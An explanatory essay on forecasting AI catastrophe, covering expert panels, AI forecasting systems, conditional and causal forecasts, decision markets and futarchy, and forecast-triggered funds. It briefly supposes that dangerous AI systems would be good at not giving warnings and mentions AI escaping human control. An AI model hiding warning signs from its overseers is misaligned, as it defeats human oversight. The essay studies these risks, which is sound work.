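Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, but by about twelve for 2030. Panelists' written explanations suggest a reason for the increase, since both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

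The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. The experts' answers therefore imply about a 31% chance of one by 2035.

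Another question shows how easily a definition can exclude a relevant event. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. The ruling follows the question's wording, but many panelists would probably have seen the suspension as the kind of event they were forecasting.

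MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's median expert, by contrast, gives 1% by 2030 even with rapid progress. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because MIT's list includes fraud and loss of privacy, which are unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity, so "catastrophic" presumably has a much milder meaning there.

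A panel's forecast depends as much on who is on the panel as on how the question is worded. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final forecast was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. A panel drawn mostly from one of these groups would report a median near that group's figure, and adding more people with similar views would only make the median look more reliable. The organizer should therefore publish how they recruited the panel and the spread of answers.

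### AI systems as forecasters

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. According to the Hindustan Times, the startup FutureSearch sells AI forecasts that take ten minutes and cost a few dollars. AI forecasting systems combine language models with software that searches for news and data. In July 2026, an FRI analysis suggested that they had matched superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. On September 5, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

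These results are impressive, but they come from ordinary questions that resolve within about four months, and the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. A conditional pair about 2050 is a different task because its questions are conditional and resolve decades later. Astral Codex Ten reports that FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the questions. Experts at FRI still thought in 2026 that AI was behind top superforecasters on conditionals, and they expect it to improve gradually, not suddenly. They are preparing a benchmark that should measure this better.

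Until those results arrive, an organizer can at least check for obvious confusion. A system that accepts the invented numbers but misreads "if C happens, will U happen?" as "will both happen?" would answer 3% instead of 15%. A test in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) could be adapted to catch this. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and someone with contradictory probabilities would accept one.) In the test, a model receives sixty days of returns on two unnamed assets. It gives the probability of a result for each asset and, separately, the probability of both results on the same day. The organizer could ask for the probabilities of C, U, both together, and U given C in separate sessions, so that the model can't see its earlier answers, and then check whether the answers are consistent.

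Developers also have ways to improve a system's forecasts, but some of them don't carry over well to rare events. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winning bots in a fall 2025 competition combined several forecasts, which should help with conditional questions too. Another technique, logistic recalibration, uses questions that have already resolved to correct a system's habitual over- or underconfidence. In one test it improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It works by adjusting the log odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement:

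new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Suppose past questions show that a system's forecasts are too close to 50%, and the best correction is a = 0 and b = 1.3. Applied to the invented pair, this would lower 15% to 9.5% and 2.5% to 0.85%. If P(C) stays at 20%, P(U) falls from 5% to about 2.6%. This change comes entirely from questions on topics such as elections and oil prices, few of which had true probabilities near 1%, and reflects no new information about AI catastrophe. The organizer should therefore ask for the uncorrected forecasts as well.

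AI forecasters don't get tired, so they can answer both branches of hundreds of conditional pairs, or all sixteen combinations of four conditions. Developers can also repeatedly give a system only the information available on some past date and have it forecast what happened next. This could test conditional forecasts over a few months, though only on branches whose conditions came true. It can't easily test 25-year forecasts, because the model would first have to unlearn everything it knew about those 25 years.

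### Forecasts on a scale of disasters

Two new services already use AI to forecast catastrophes. One is the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), which the columnist Harford described in the Financial Times in September 2026. Its contributors include Philip Tetlock, a pioneer of forecasting research. AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of 10% of humanity. They put the chance of the largest AI-caused disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. These figures are compatible with LEAP's, perhaps partly because the systems can read what human experts have published.

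The other service is Metaculus' Autocast, which forecasts any question a user types in. The writer Hanania tried it in a livestream with Metaculus' director of product, and one of their questions was whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Autocast answers in minutes, but scores on short-range questions don't show how good its answer to a question like that is.

One advantage of AIRO's scale is that people can check its forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens. Readers can also use the scale to calculate conditional forecasts without asking forecasters for them. An event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least a thousand people, so the probability of the larger disaster, given one that kills at least a thousand, is the probability of the former divided by the probability of the latter. For example, using LEAP's figures, if a catastrophe by 2050 has a probability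 between 1% and 5%, and an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage has a probability of 62%, the risk of catastrophe given such an event is between about 1.6% and 8%.

However, the 62% includes futures in which the catastrophe itself is the first serious event, so it is not the risk after a warning shot. If AI caused 60 deaths in 2029 and nothing worse followed that year, someone would need a separate estimate of how likely a catastrophe was from then on. To get it, the organizer has to specify that the smaller disaster has happened by a certain date, that the larger one has not, and that the forecast covers the remaining years.

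### Whether anyone should rely on these numbers

The most thorough case against such forecasts is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. They wrote it in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026, saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence. They argue that people should also ask for evidence behind an estimate of AI risk, because a probability can be a guess.

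Most risk estimates rely on past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but no record exists of similar AI catastrophes. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as substitutes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A reliable theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because the system is purely physical, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and expressing it as a percentage makes it look better founded than it is.

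Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. Governments might use these probabilities to justify burdensome policies, such as restrictions on releasing models openly, and should be able to explain their reasons to the people affected. Saying that a panel's median was 5% explains little. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty or object to the forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

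The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her comparison of two sets of forecasts. Nine forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while 89 superforecasters and other experts in a study put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Her comparison exaggerates the gap because the outcomes and deadlines differ, but better-matched forecasts also differ widely. In a December 2024 survey cited by Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers put extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

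A reader of Hanania's post argues that policy doesn't need precise numbers, because 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for much the same response, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That is convincing for 2% and 17%, but less so for 0.12% and 20%, the forecasts of FRI's two camps. Another reader notes that some low forecasts probably assume that governments will regulate AI. If so, it makes no sense to cite them as a reason not to regulate.

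FRI's Ezra Karger offers a more modest defense. He has doubts about forecasts of unlikely events, but he told Rodriguez and Harris that it is very important to record the numbers and how they compare. Someone who writes down 15% and 2.5% has at least committed to what a test result would mean to them, and other people can ask why, whereas a claim like "AI is a serious concern" is too vague to ever turn out wrong.

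Forecasters can also answer the complaint about missing methods by showing their steps. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses an explicit model to turn evaluation results into an annual risk, with estimates from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed it and arrived at similar medians. A critic can dispute one step of such a model without rejecting the whole estimate. The approach works best for biological risk, where past epidemics and attacks provide some data. For a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes human control, most steps would be guesses.

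Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, which is another reason for caution. Astral Codex Ten cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. Some experts see no deep fault in this, because AI abilities tend to advance together, so several years of misses may amount to one large mistake that won't necessarily continue. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method of starting from how often something has happened and adjusting slightly works badly for AI.

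Telling an AI forecaster to assume a faster timeline doesn't seem to fix the problem. FRI's experts said the forecaster just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

The two biology surveys suggest that forecasters may err in opposite directions on the two parts of a conditional forecast. They expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a test, but they overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. If that pattern holds for the invented pair, 20% is too low for P(C) and 15% is too high for the risk given C. Suppose the right figures are 40% and 8.75%, and the not-C branch stays at 2.5%. P(U) is then 3.5% + 1.5%, which is still 5%, so the overall estimate would be right even though both of those figures were badly wrong.

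Two surveys are weak evidence for such a pattern, but an organizer can check for it with little extra work. After scoring the forecast of C in March 2028, the organizer can ask the same people for P(U) again and compare each answer with the conditional forecast that person had given for that result before it was known.

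## Using conditional forecasts to choose a response

Suppose the evaluation finding appears and forecasters raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 15%, as they said they would. The new estimate is only a little help to a government or an AI developer deciding what to do, because it doesn't show how much a pause in AI development, a new law or better security would reduce the risk.

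Asking forecasters for the risk of catastrophe if the government pauses AI development, and the risk if it doesn't, won't reliably show whether a pause would help. Governments are more likely to pause when AI is dangerous, so even perfectly accurate answers can make a helpful pause look harmful.

### What a warning shot reveals and what it causes

The same difficulty came up in the comments on FRI's summary of its conditional trees study. According to one figure, experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. Will Aldred wrote that this surprised him. He accepted that a warning shot would probably mean AI is more dangerous than people had thought. But he said it might also prompt AI leaders, policymakers and the public to take the risk seriously, and he found it far from obvious which effect was larger. He added that the most dangerous AI systems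 would probably be good at not giving warnings.

FRI gave three possible explanations in its reply. First, only four to six experts had made forecasts about each event, so no single number deserved much weight. Second, the warning shot was administrative disempowerment, which might not provoke a useful reaction or might be especially hard to recover from. Third, the concerned group in FRI's adversarial collaboration, which overlapped substantially with these experts, had expected lower risk after escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage, mostly for the reasons Aldred gave.

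The comparison with the concerned group is less reliable than it sounds, because the group's forecast was below its overall 20% on only one of that study's two questions about escalating warning shots. Differences in wording, or in who answered, may have been enough to reverse the result.

A single conditional forecast can't settle the matter because it mixes the two effects. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, after the invented finding, the risk of catastrophe would be 30% if nobody responded and 10% if governments responded strongly. If a strong response has a 75% chance, the forecast is:

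0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%

Another forecaster might also write 15% but believe that no response would make any difference. The two agree on the forecast but disagree about whether to act. If officials decide that a 15% risk is acceptable and do nothing, the first forecaster would then put the risk at 30%.

The organizer should therefore ask for the risk if nobody responds, the risk after a stated response, and the probability of that response. People tend to leave out the last, but a warning shot lowers the risk only if somebody has a workable plan and enough influence to get it adopted, and the plan works. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face attack is some evidence that a warning shot can change a company's behavior, but little evidence about whether the risk of catastrophe by 2050 went down.

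### A pause that looks dangerous

Here is an invented example, separate from the main pair. Half of all possible worlds are dangerous, because AI in them is hard to control, and half are safe. A model fails a key evaluation in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the safe ones, and the government pauses AI development whenever that happens. A pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% in the dangerous worlds and from 2% to 1% in the safe ones.

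Out of a thousand futures, these numbers of catastrophes occur:

| | Dangerous worlds | Safe worlds | All worlds | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 40 in 400 | 1 in 100 | 41 in 500 | 8.2% |
| No pause | 20 in 100 | 8 in 400 | 28 in 500 | 5.6% |

A forecaster who believes all of this and makes no mistakes will put the chance of catastrophe at 8.2% with a pause and 5.6% without. But there would be 55 catastrophes if the government paused in every future and 110 if it never did. Anyone who took the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of pausing would wrongly conclude that a pause makes catastrophe almost one and a half times as likely.

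The 8.2% is correct for someone who learns only that the government has paused. That person should become more worried, because the pause is a sign that a model failed. Using the same figure to decide whether to pause is a mistake. Statisticians call this problem confounding, and it is also why a hospital can have a high death rate while making its patients healthier. Statisticians distinguish P(U given pause), the risk once one sees a pause, from P(U given do(pause)), the risk if someone imposes a pause whatever the circumstances. In this example, the second figure is 5.5%.

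### One market for each possible action

Robin Hanson, who designed the automated market maker described earlier, proposed in 1999 that organizations use conditional markets to make decisions. In a decision market, the organizer runs one market for each available action, chooses the action with the best predicted outcome, and calls off the bets on the others. Hanson's *Policy Markets* gives the example of bets on whether the United States will go to war. One price applies if voters elect Bill Clinton and another if they don't, and the difference is meant to help voters choose.

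Hanson later extended the idea into a form of government he calls futarchy. Hahn and Tetlock (2006) quote its basic rule: a proposal becomes law when prices in an approved betting market clearly indicate that it would increase national welfare. Welfare would include things like lifespan and leisure as well as income. No country uses futarchy, but conditional markets have a longer record as a source of advice. Berg and Rietz describe markets from the 1996 American presidential election that forecast how the vote would split under each possible Republican nominee.

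For a pause, the government would open one market on U given a pause and another on U given no pause, then choose the action with the lower price. Even without confounding, this gives traders a reason to lie. Othman and Sandholm first analyzed the problem formally in 2010, and *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, illustrates it with a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert knows that A's chance is really 70%. If the expert reveals this, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing for improving the forecast about A. But if the expert pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A. The expert then profits from having corrected A's forecast and loses nothing on the false bet about B, because that bet is called off.

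A trader can use the same trick when a government is deciding whether to pause AI development. Suppose prices put the risk of catastrophe at 10% with a pause and 8% without, and a trader knows that the second figure should be 14%. With Hanson's market maker and b at $1,000, correcting it has an expected profit of about $20, but only if the government doesn't pause. If the trader only makes this correction, the pause looks safer, so the government pauses and the trader gets a refund. The trader does better by also pushing the price with a pause up to 20%. The government then doesn't pause, and accepts a 14% risk instead of 10%.

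Any trader with enough money can manipulate the market here, because the prices determine which bets count. In the earlier cases, a manipulator had to control the test result.

### Choosing by lottery

Chen and colleagues found a way to reward honest forecasts. The government announces that it will choose an action by lottery, with known chances that favor the one with the lower predicted risk. It then divides each payout by the chance of choosing the action that the bet was about. If the favored action has a 95% chance and the other has 5%, gains and losses are about 1.05 times the usual size for bets on the favored action and 20 times for bets on the other.

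The trader who knows the 14% figure now has no reason to influence the decision. The trader expects to make $20 from the correction whether the government will probably pause (5% × 20 × $20) or probably won't (95% × 1.05 × $20). Pushing the price with a pause from 10% to 20% used to be free, but it now has an expected loss of about $37 because that bet might also count. That is more than the profit from the correction.

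This scaling also removes the confounding, provided the government's choice depends only on the prices and the lottery. Dividing by the chance of each action gives each possible future the same weight on both branches, as pollsters give extra weight to groups they have undersampled. In the worked example, traders betting before the evaluation would arrive at 5.5% with a pause and 11% without one.

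Chen and colleagues also prove that every action must have some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, forecasts about that action can never be scored, and no payment rule can make honesty the single best strategy. The chance can be small, but the sponsor's possible loss grows as it shrinks. With b at $1,000 and an opening price of 10%, the sponsor's usual maximum loss of $2,303 rises to about $46,000 for an action with a 5% chance and $230,000 for one with a 1% chance. Traders need more money too, since at a 5% chance the honest correction that could normally lose $67 could lose about $1,350. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that such a market can run on ordinary buying and selling of contracts, with the same expected payoffs.

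A government is unlikely to accept a lottery over whether to pause. In the worked example, four-fifths of the worlds in which a model fails the evaluation are dangerous, so the risk after a failure is 8.2% with a pause and 16.4% without one. A lottery with a 5% chance of not pausing adds 0.41 percentage points to the risk of a disaster that kills more than 800 million people, or over three million expected deaths. Cutting the chance to 0.1% reduces the expected deaths to about 66,000 but multiplies the payouts by a thousand. The lottery would give forecasters better incentives, but nobody could check their forecasts until 2050.

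Officials would also be under great pressure to ignore a lottery result that required them to carry on after an alarming test. If traders expect officials to ignore it, they have no incentive to be honest. Chen and colleagues concede that this problem arises even for the manager, since nobody believes that a manager will risk hiring the slower developer just to keep traders honest.

AI developers could accept making smaller choices at random. A company might choose randomly between two monitoring systems that its engineers consider about equally good, or between a four-week pause and a six-week one, and let people forecast the number of serious security incidents over the next six months. The company would lose little by doing this, and the forecasts could be scored quickly. This would test the method but provide little information about the risk of catastrophe by 2050.

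Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) later suggested, in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, replacing the lottery with one expert, who recommends an action and is paid according to how well things turn out. An expert paid this way wants the same outcome as the decision maker. But the decision maker gets only a recommendation, with no probabilities to examine, and for U the outcome is again not known until 2050.

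All of these schemes assume that forecasters don't care which action is chosen. An AI company employee whose shares would lose $100,000 in a pause does care. Boutilier (2012) proposes compensating such experts, so this employee would receive about $100,000 if the government imposed a pause. He also works out limits on how far an expert will distort a forecast when the organizer knows the expert's stake only roughly. A government would have to justify paying AI companies' staff for their losses in a pause, and choosing forecasters with no stake is simpler.

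### The dispute over whether these markets can show causes

People have known for years that conditional prices can mislead decision makers. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), LessWrong user Anders_H gave an example in which the choice of president has no effect on the chance of a nuclear attack. The chance is 2/7 whoever takes office, but it looks different after conditioning on who won. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made the argument much more forcefully in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), claiming that the whole concept of futarchy is faulty and that letting the market make the decision doesn't fix it.

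Dynomight's main example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for coin B because they win if it always lands heads and get a refund if somebody discovers that it always lands tails and its price collapses.

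A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran this as a real market, in which he would reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before it closed. Traders quickly bid coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

A decision about AI could easily have the same structure. Suppose a developer can either pause, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, or train a model with a new monitoring tool. The tool is equally likely to work, which makes the risk 1%, or to fail, which makes it 20%, so training today carries a 10.5% risk. If testers will report on the tool before the developer decides, traders will price the risk of training at about 1%, because a bad report would lead the developer to pause and the traders' bets would be refunded. A developer who waits for the report can use that price, but one who relies on it to start training before the report takes on about ten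 times the risk it shows.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can fix this if bets are called off whenever the price ends below some level. Two traders who agree about every case in which the bet stands will expect the same payout and pay the same price, even if they disagree about the cases that end in a refund and therefore about what the action would do. The proof doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because their lottery gives every action some chance of going ahead.

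Hanson accepts that the coin prices are badly biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* argues that the bias appears only when traders set prices, then new information comes out, and then someone decides based on it. Hanson proposes opening the market just before the decision and including "wait" as one of the options. He also says that if the people deciding know something traders don't, they should reveal it or be allowed to trade. In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he plots many possible relationships between the outcomes of two actions and finds that the bias rarely changes which action looks better.

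Others take positions in between. One reply to Dynomight argues that refunds distort the price of an action only while it seems unlikely to be chosen. As the action becomes likely to be chosen, its buyers have to worry that their bets will count, and those who don't believe in it will sell. On this view, the market might still pick the right action, even though the prices of the rejected actions mean little. The Manifold article compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a real defect of elections that careful design can limit.

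*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes a stronger case against the markets. It claims that the bias survives even when nobody outside the market has secret information, because traders learn from the market's own choice. Its example is a rescue package for an economy that may be heading into a crisis. Traders believe that the market would approve a rescue only if many of them had seen bad signs. They therefore have to treat approval as bad news and price bets that depend on it for bad times. A useful package can be rejected for that reason alone. The effect is largest when people are most unsure about the state of the world.

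A pause in AI development looks much like that rescue package, because it's a remedy for bad situations and few people agree on how bad the situation is.

The experimental evidence is mostly inconclusive. The coin market shows that traders respond to refunds as Dynomight predicted, but Bailey built it to produce that result. In another Manifold experiment, traders used decision markets to play rock paper scissors against a user named Tumbles, who locked in each move before the betting opened. The market won the match 4–3, but random guessing would win half the time. The critics' best real-world evidence comes from Ford, where employees bet on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Prices for the weaker features were far too high. Employees may have reasoned that Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit, but the researchers who studied the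 market also learned that Ford may have refunded some of these bets.

Both sides agree that prices mislead when the decision depends on information the prices don't reflect, and they disagree largely about how often that happens. Hanson's conditions seem achievable for a company replacing its chief executive on an announced date. They look much harder to meet for an AI pause, where officials have classified briefings, developers have unpublished test results, and the decision could come on any day.

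### Cheaper ways to get closer to causes

Asking just before the decision is probably the best of the partial remedies. In the worked example, the organizer would wait until the evaluation result was public and then ask for the risk with and without a pause. Forecasters would already know that a model had failed, so they would learn nothing more about the danger from a pause, and they would answer 8.2% with a pause and 16.4% without one. This works only if the government's decision no longer depends on hidden information. Letting officials trade, as Hanson suggests, would conflict with the rule against insiders in the complete pair, so it's better for officials to publish what they know, or at least to state in advance how they will decide.

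Making a small share of decisions at random helps only a little. If a coin flip settled 5% of the government's decisions in the worked example, the conditional forecasts would move only from 8.2% to 8.1% with a pause and from 5.6% to 5.9% without one. About a third of all decisions would have to be random before pausing looked as good as carrying on. The organizer has to ask separately about the random cases. Hanson proposes randomly canceling 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, arguing that skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A commenter on his post pointed out that the market would need to be conditional on the random cancellation. The prices would then be 8.2% for pauses that went ahead and 16.4% for pauses that the lottery canceled, which is the right comparison. But the government would still put lives at risk whenever it canceled a pause.

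Manipulation is also cheap when bets count only in randomly decided cases. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical company, Pork, Inc., that wants a government contract. Officials follow the higher price 80% of the time, and bets count only in the 1% of cases decided by a coin flip. By keeping its price high, Pork wins the contract 79.2% of the time and risks its stake only 0.5% of the time, so it can afford to stake almost 160 times the contract's value. Scaling the payouts as Chen and colleagues require would cut that maximum stake by a factor of 200, to about 80% of the contract's value, but somebody would have to guarantee payouts 200 times the normal size.

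Forecasters can also condition on more variables. Separate forecasts for each evaluation result, with and without a pause, would remove the confounding in the worked example. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. Researchers at FRI regard a causal forecast as essentially a combination of conditional ones, and at least one company already uses a similar approach, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out a variable that matters. It also fails when the government strictly follows its own rule. If every failed evaluation leads to a pause, a failure without a pause never occurs, so nobody can score a forecast about it.

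FRI is looking for a way to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. A researcher can load a saved game, change only one thing and play it again many times to see what the change causes. Real events can't be replayed this way. Comparing an AI system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with the replays would show how much accuracy it loses from ordinary to conditional questions, and from conditional to causal ones. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the losses may be similar. If a system confuses observing a pause with imposing one in Freeciv, it shouldn't be used to advise anybody on a real pause.

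An organizer who pays panel members a fixed fee can ask them the causal question directly, which a market cannot do. This loses nothing, because nobody will score the members' answers on U before 2050. For the worked example, each member would estimate the chance that the world is dangerous and the risk in each kind of world with and without a pause. The organizer could then calculate the effect of a pause after any test result. Members may still mistakenly treat the pause as a sign that the world is dangerous, so the organizer should state in the question that the pause happens for an unrelated reason, such as a court ruling on a different matter.

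### Money that moves when a forecast does

A funder can choose an action in advance and let a forecast determine when it starts, rather than asking forecasters which action is best. Relief agencies do something similar when they use weather forecasts to prepare for floods. Sempere's 2026 essay, *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, proposes this approach for AI. For example, a funder could commit to releasing $100 million once a trusted forecast gives a 5%, 50% or 75% chance of a cyberattack that uses AI and does more than $1 billion of damage. People could then start work before the damage is done, instead of waiting for an attack to trigger the funding.

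These commitments cost little if the danger never appears, so even a funder who considers the attack impossible should be willing to sign. Sempere also suggests that an insurer could sell catastrophe cover, perhaps at five cents on the dollar, so that organizations working on emergencies would have more money when one arrived. He wants funders to invest in rapid response as well, and not to rely too much on a fixed list of dangers, because the real threat may be one that nobody listed.

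A forecast that triggers a response also has to account for the effect of that response. Suppose a fund would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 8% to 3%, and it opens when the forecast reaches 5%. Any forecast of 5% or higher opens the fund and makes the risk 3%, while any lower forecast keeps it closed and leaves the risk at 8%, so no forecast is correct. Traders might settle on a price just below 5%, believing the fund has a 60% chance of opening, but the price would then mostly reflect where the funder set the threshold.

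A small first release of money avoids this contradiction. If it would lower the risk only from 8% to 6%, a forecast of 6% triggers the release and stays correct. A funder can also ask what the risk would be if the fund spent nothing. A panel can answer that question, but a market can't settle it once the money is spent. Keeping the trigger secret would work too, but forecasters try harder when they know an important decision depends on them, and a funder can easily break a secret promise.

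Manipulation is a bigger worry with a market price than with a panel. Pushing the price of U from 4% to 5% costs about $10 with b at $1,000, and only about $10,500 with b at $1 million. Both amounts are small for anyone who hopes to receive part of $100 million. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but few would tie up their money in a question that resolves in 2050. A developer that would face restrictions can push the price down instead. Moving it from 6% to 4% costs about $405 with b at $1,000, and the developer gets back about $426 in 2050 unless the catastrophe happens.

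Hanson has long argued that manipulation isn't a serious problem, because manipulators lose money to better-informed traders. The Manifold article calls this completely false, citing a study on its own site, and notes that a manipulator may have other ways to earn the money back. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* reaches a similar conclusion about cryptocurrency projects that let markets approve proposals. It describes how a proposer can make approval look profitable without creating matching value, and argues that human reviewers must screen proposals.

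Panels can also be abused in less obvious ways. Sempere warns that forecasts can serve as propaganda if the organizer writes leading questions, picks sympathetic forecasters and asks for probabilities without stakes. A paid panel on AI catastrophe has no stakes almost by definition, so the organizer has to be strict about how questions are worded and who is on the panel. Critics who already consider such probabilities too unreliable for policy will object even more if a probability automatically triggers spending. Voluntary funds are easier to defend than restrictions because they don't bind anyone else.

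For the invented pair, a funder could rely partly on the finding and partly on the panel:

> The fund releases $50 million if condition C resolves Yes. It releases another $50 million if, on March 15 of any year from 2028 to 2032, at least two-thirds of the panel answer 5% or more to this question: "How likely is outcome U if this fund spends nothing more?" The organizer recruits half the panel from people concerned about AI risk and half from skeptics, and publishes every answer. Nobody may serve on the panel if they or their employer could receive money from the fund. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and their staff may not receive any.

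The first payment doesn't depend on a forecast, so nobody can influence it by manipulating a market price. The second payment requires at least a third of the skeptics to put the risk at 5% or more, far above the 0.12% that FRI's skeptics gave in 2023. It also covers dangers the finding doesn't mention, since panelists can raise their answers for any reason. The two-thirds rule is safer than a median because the median of an evenly divided panel can jump from one camp's view to the other's when a single member leaves.
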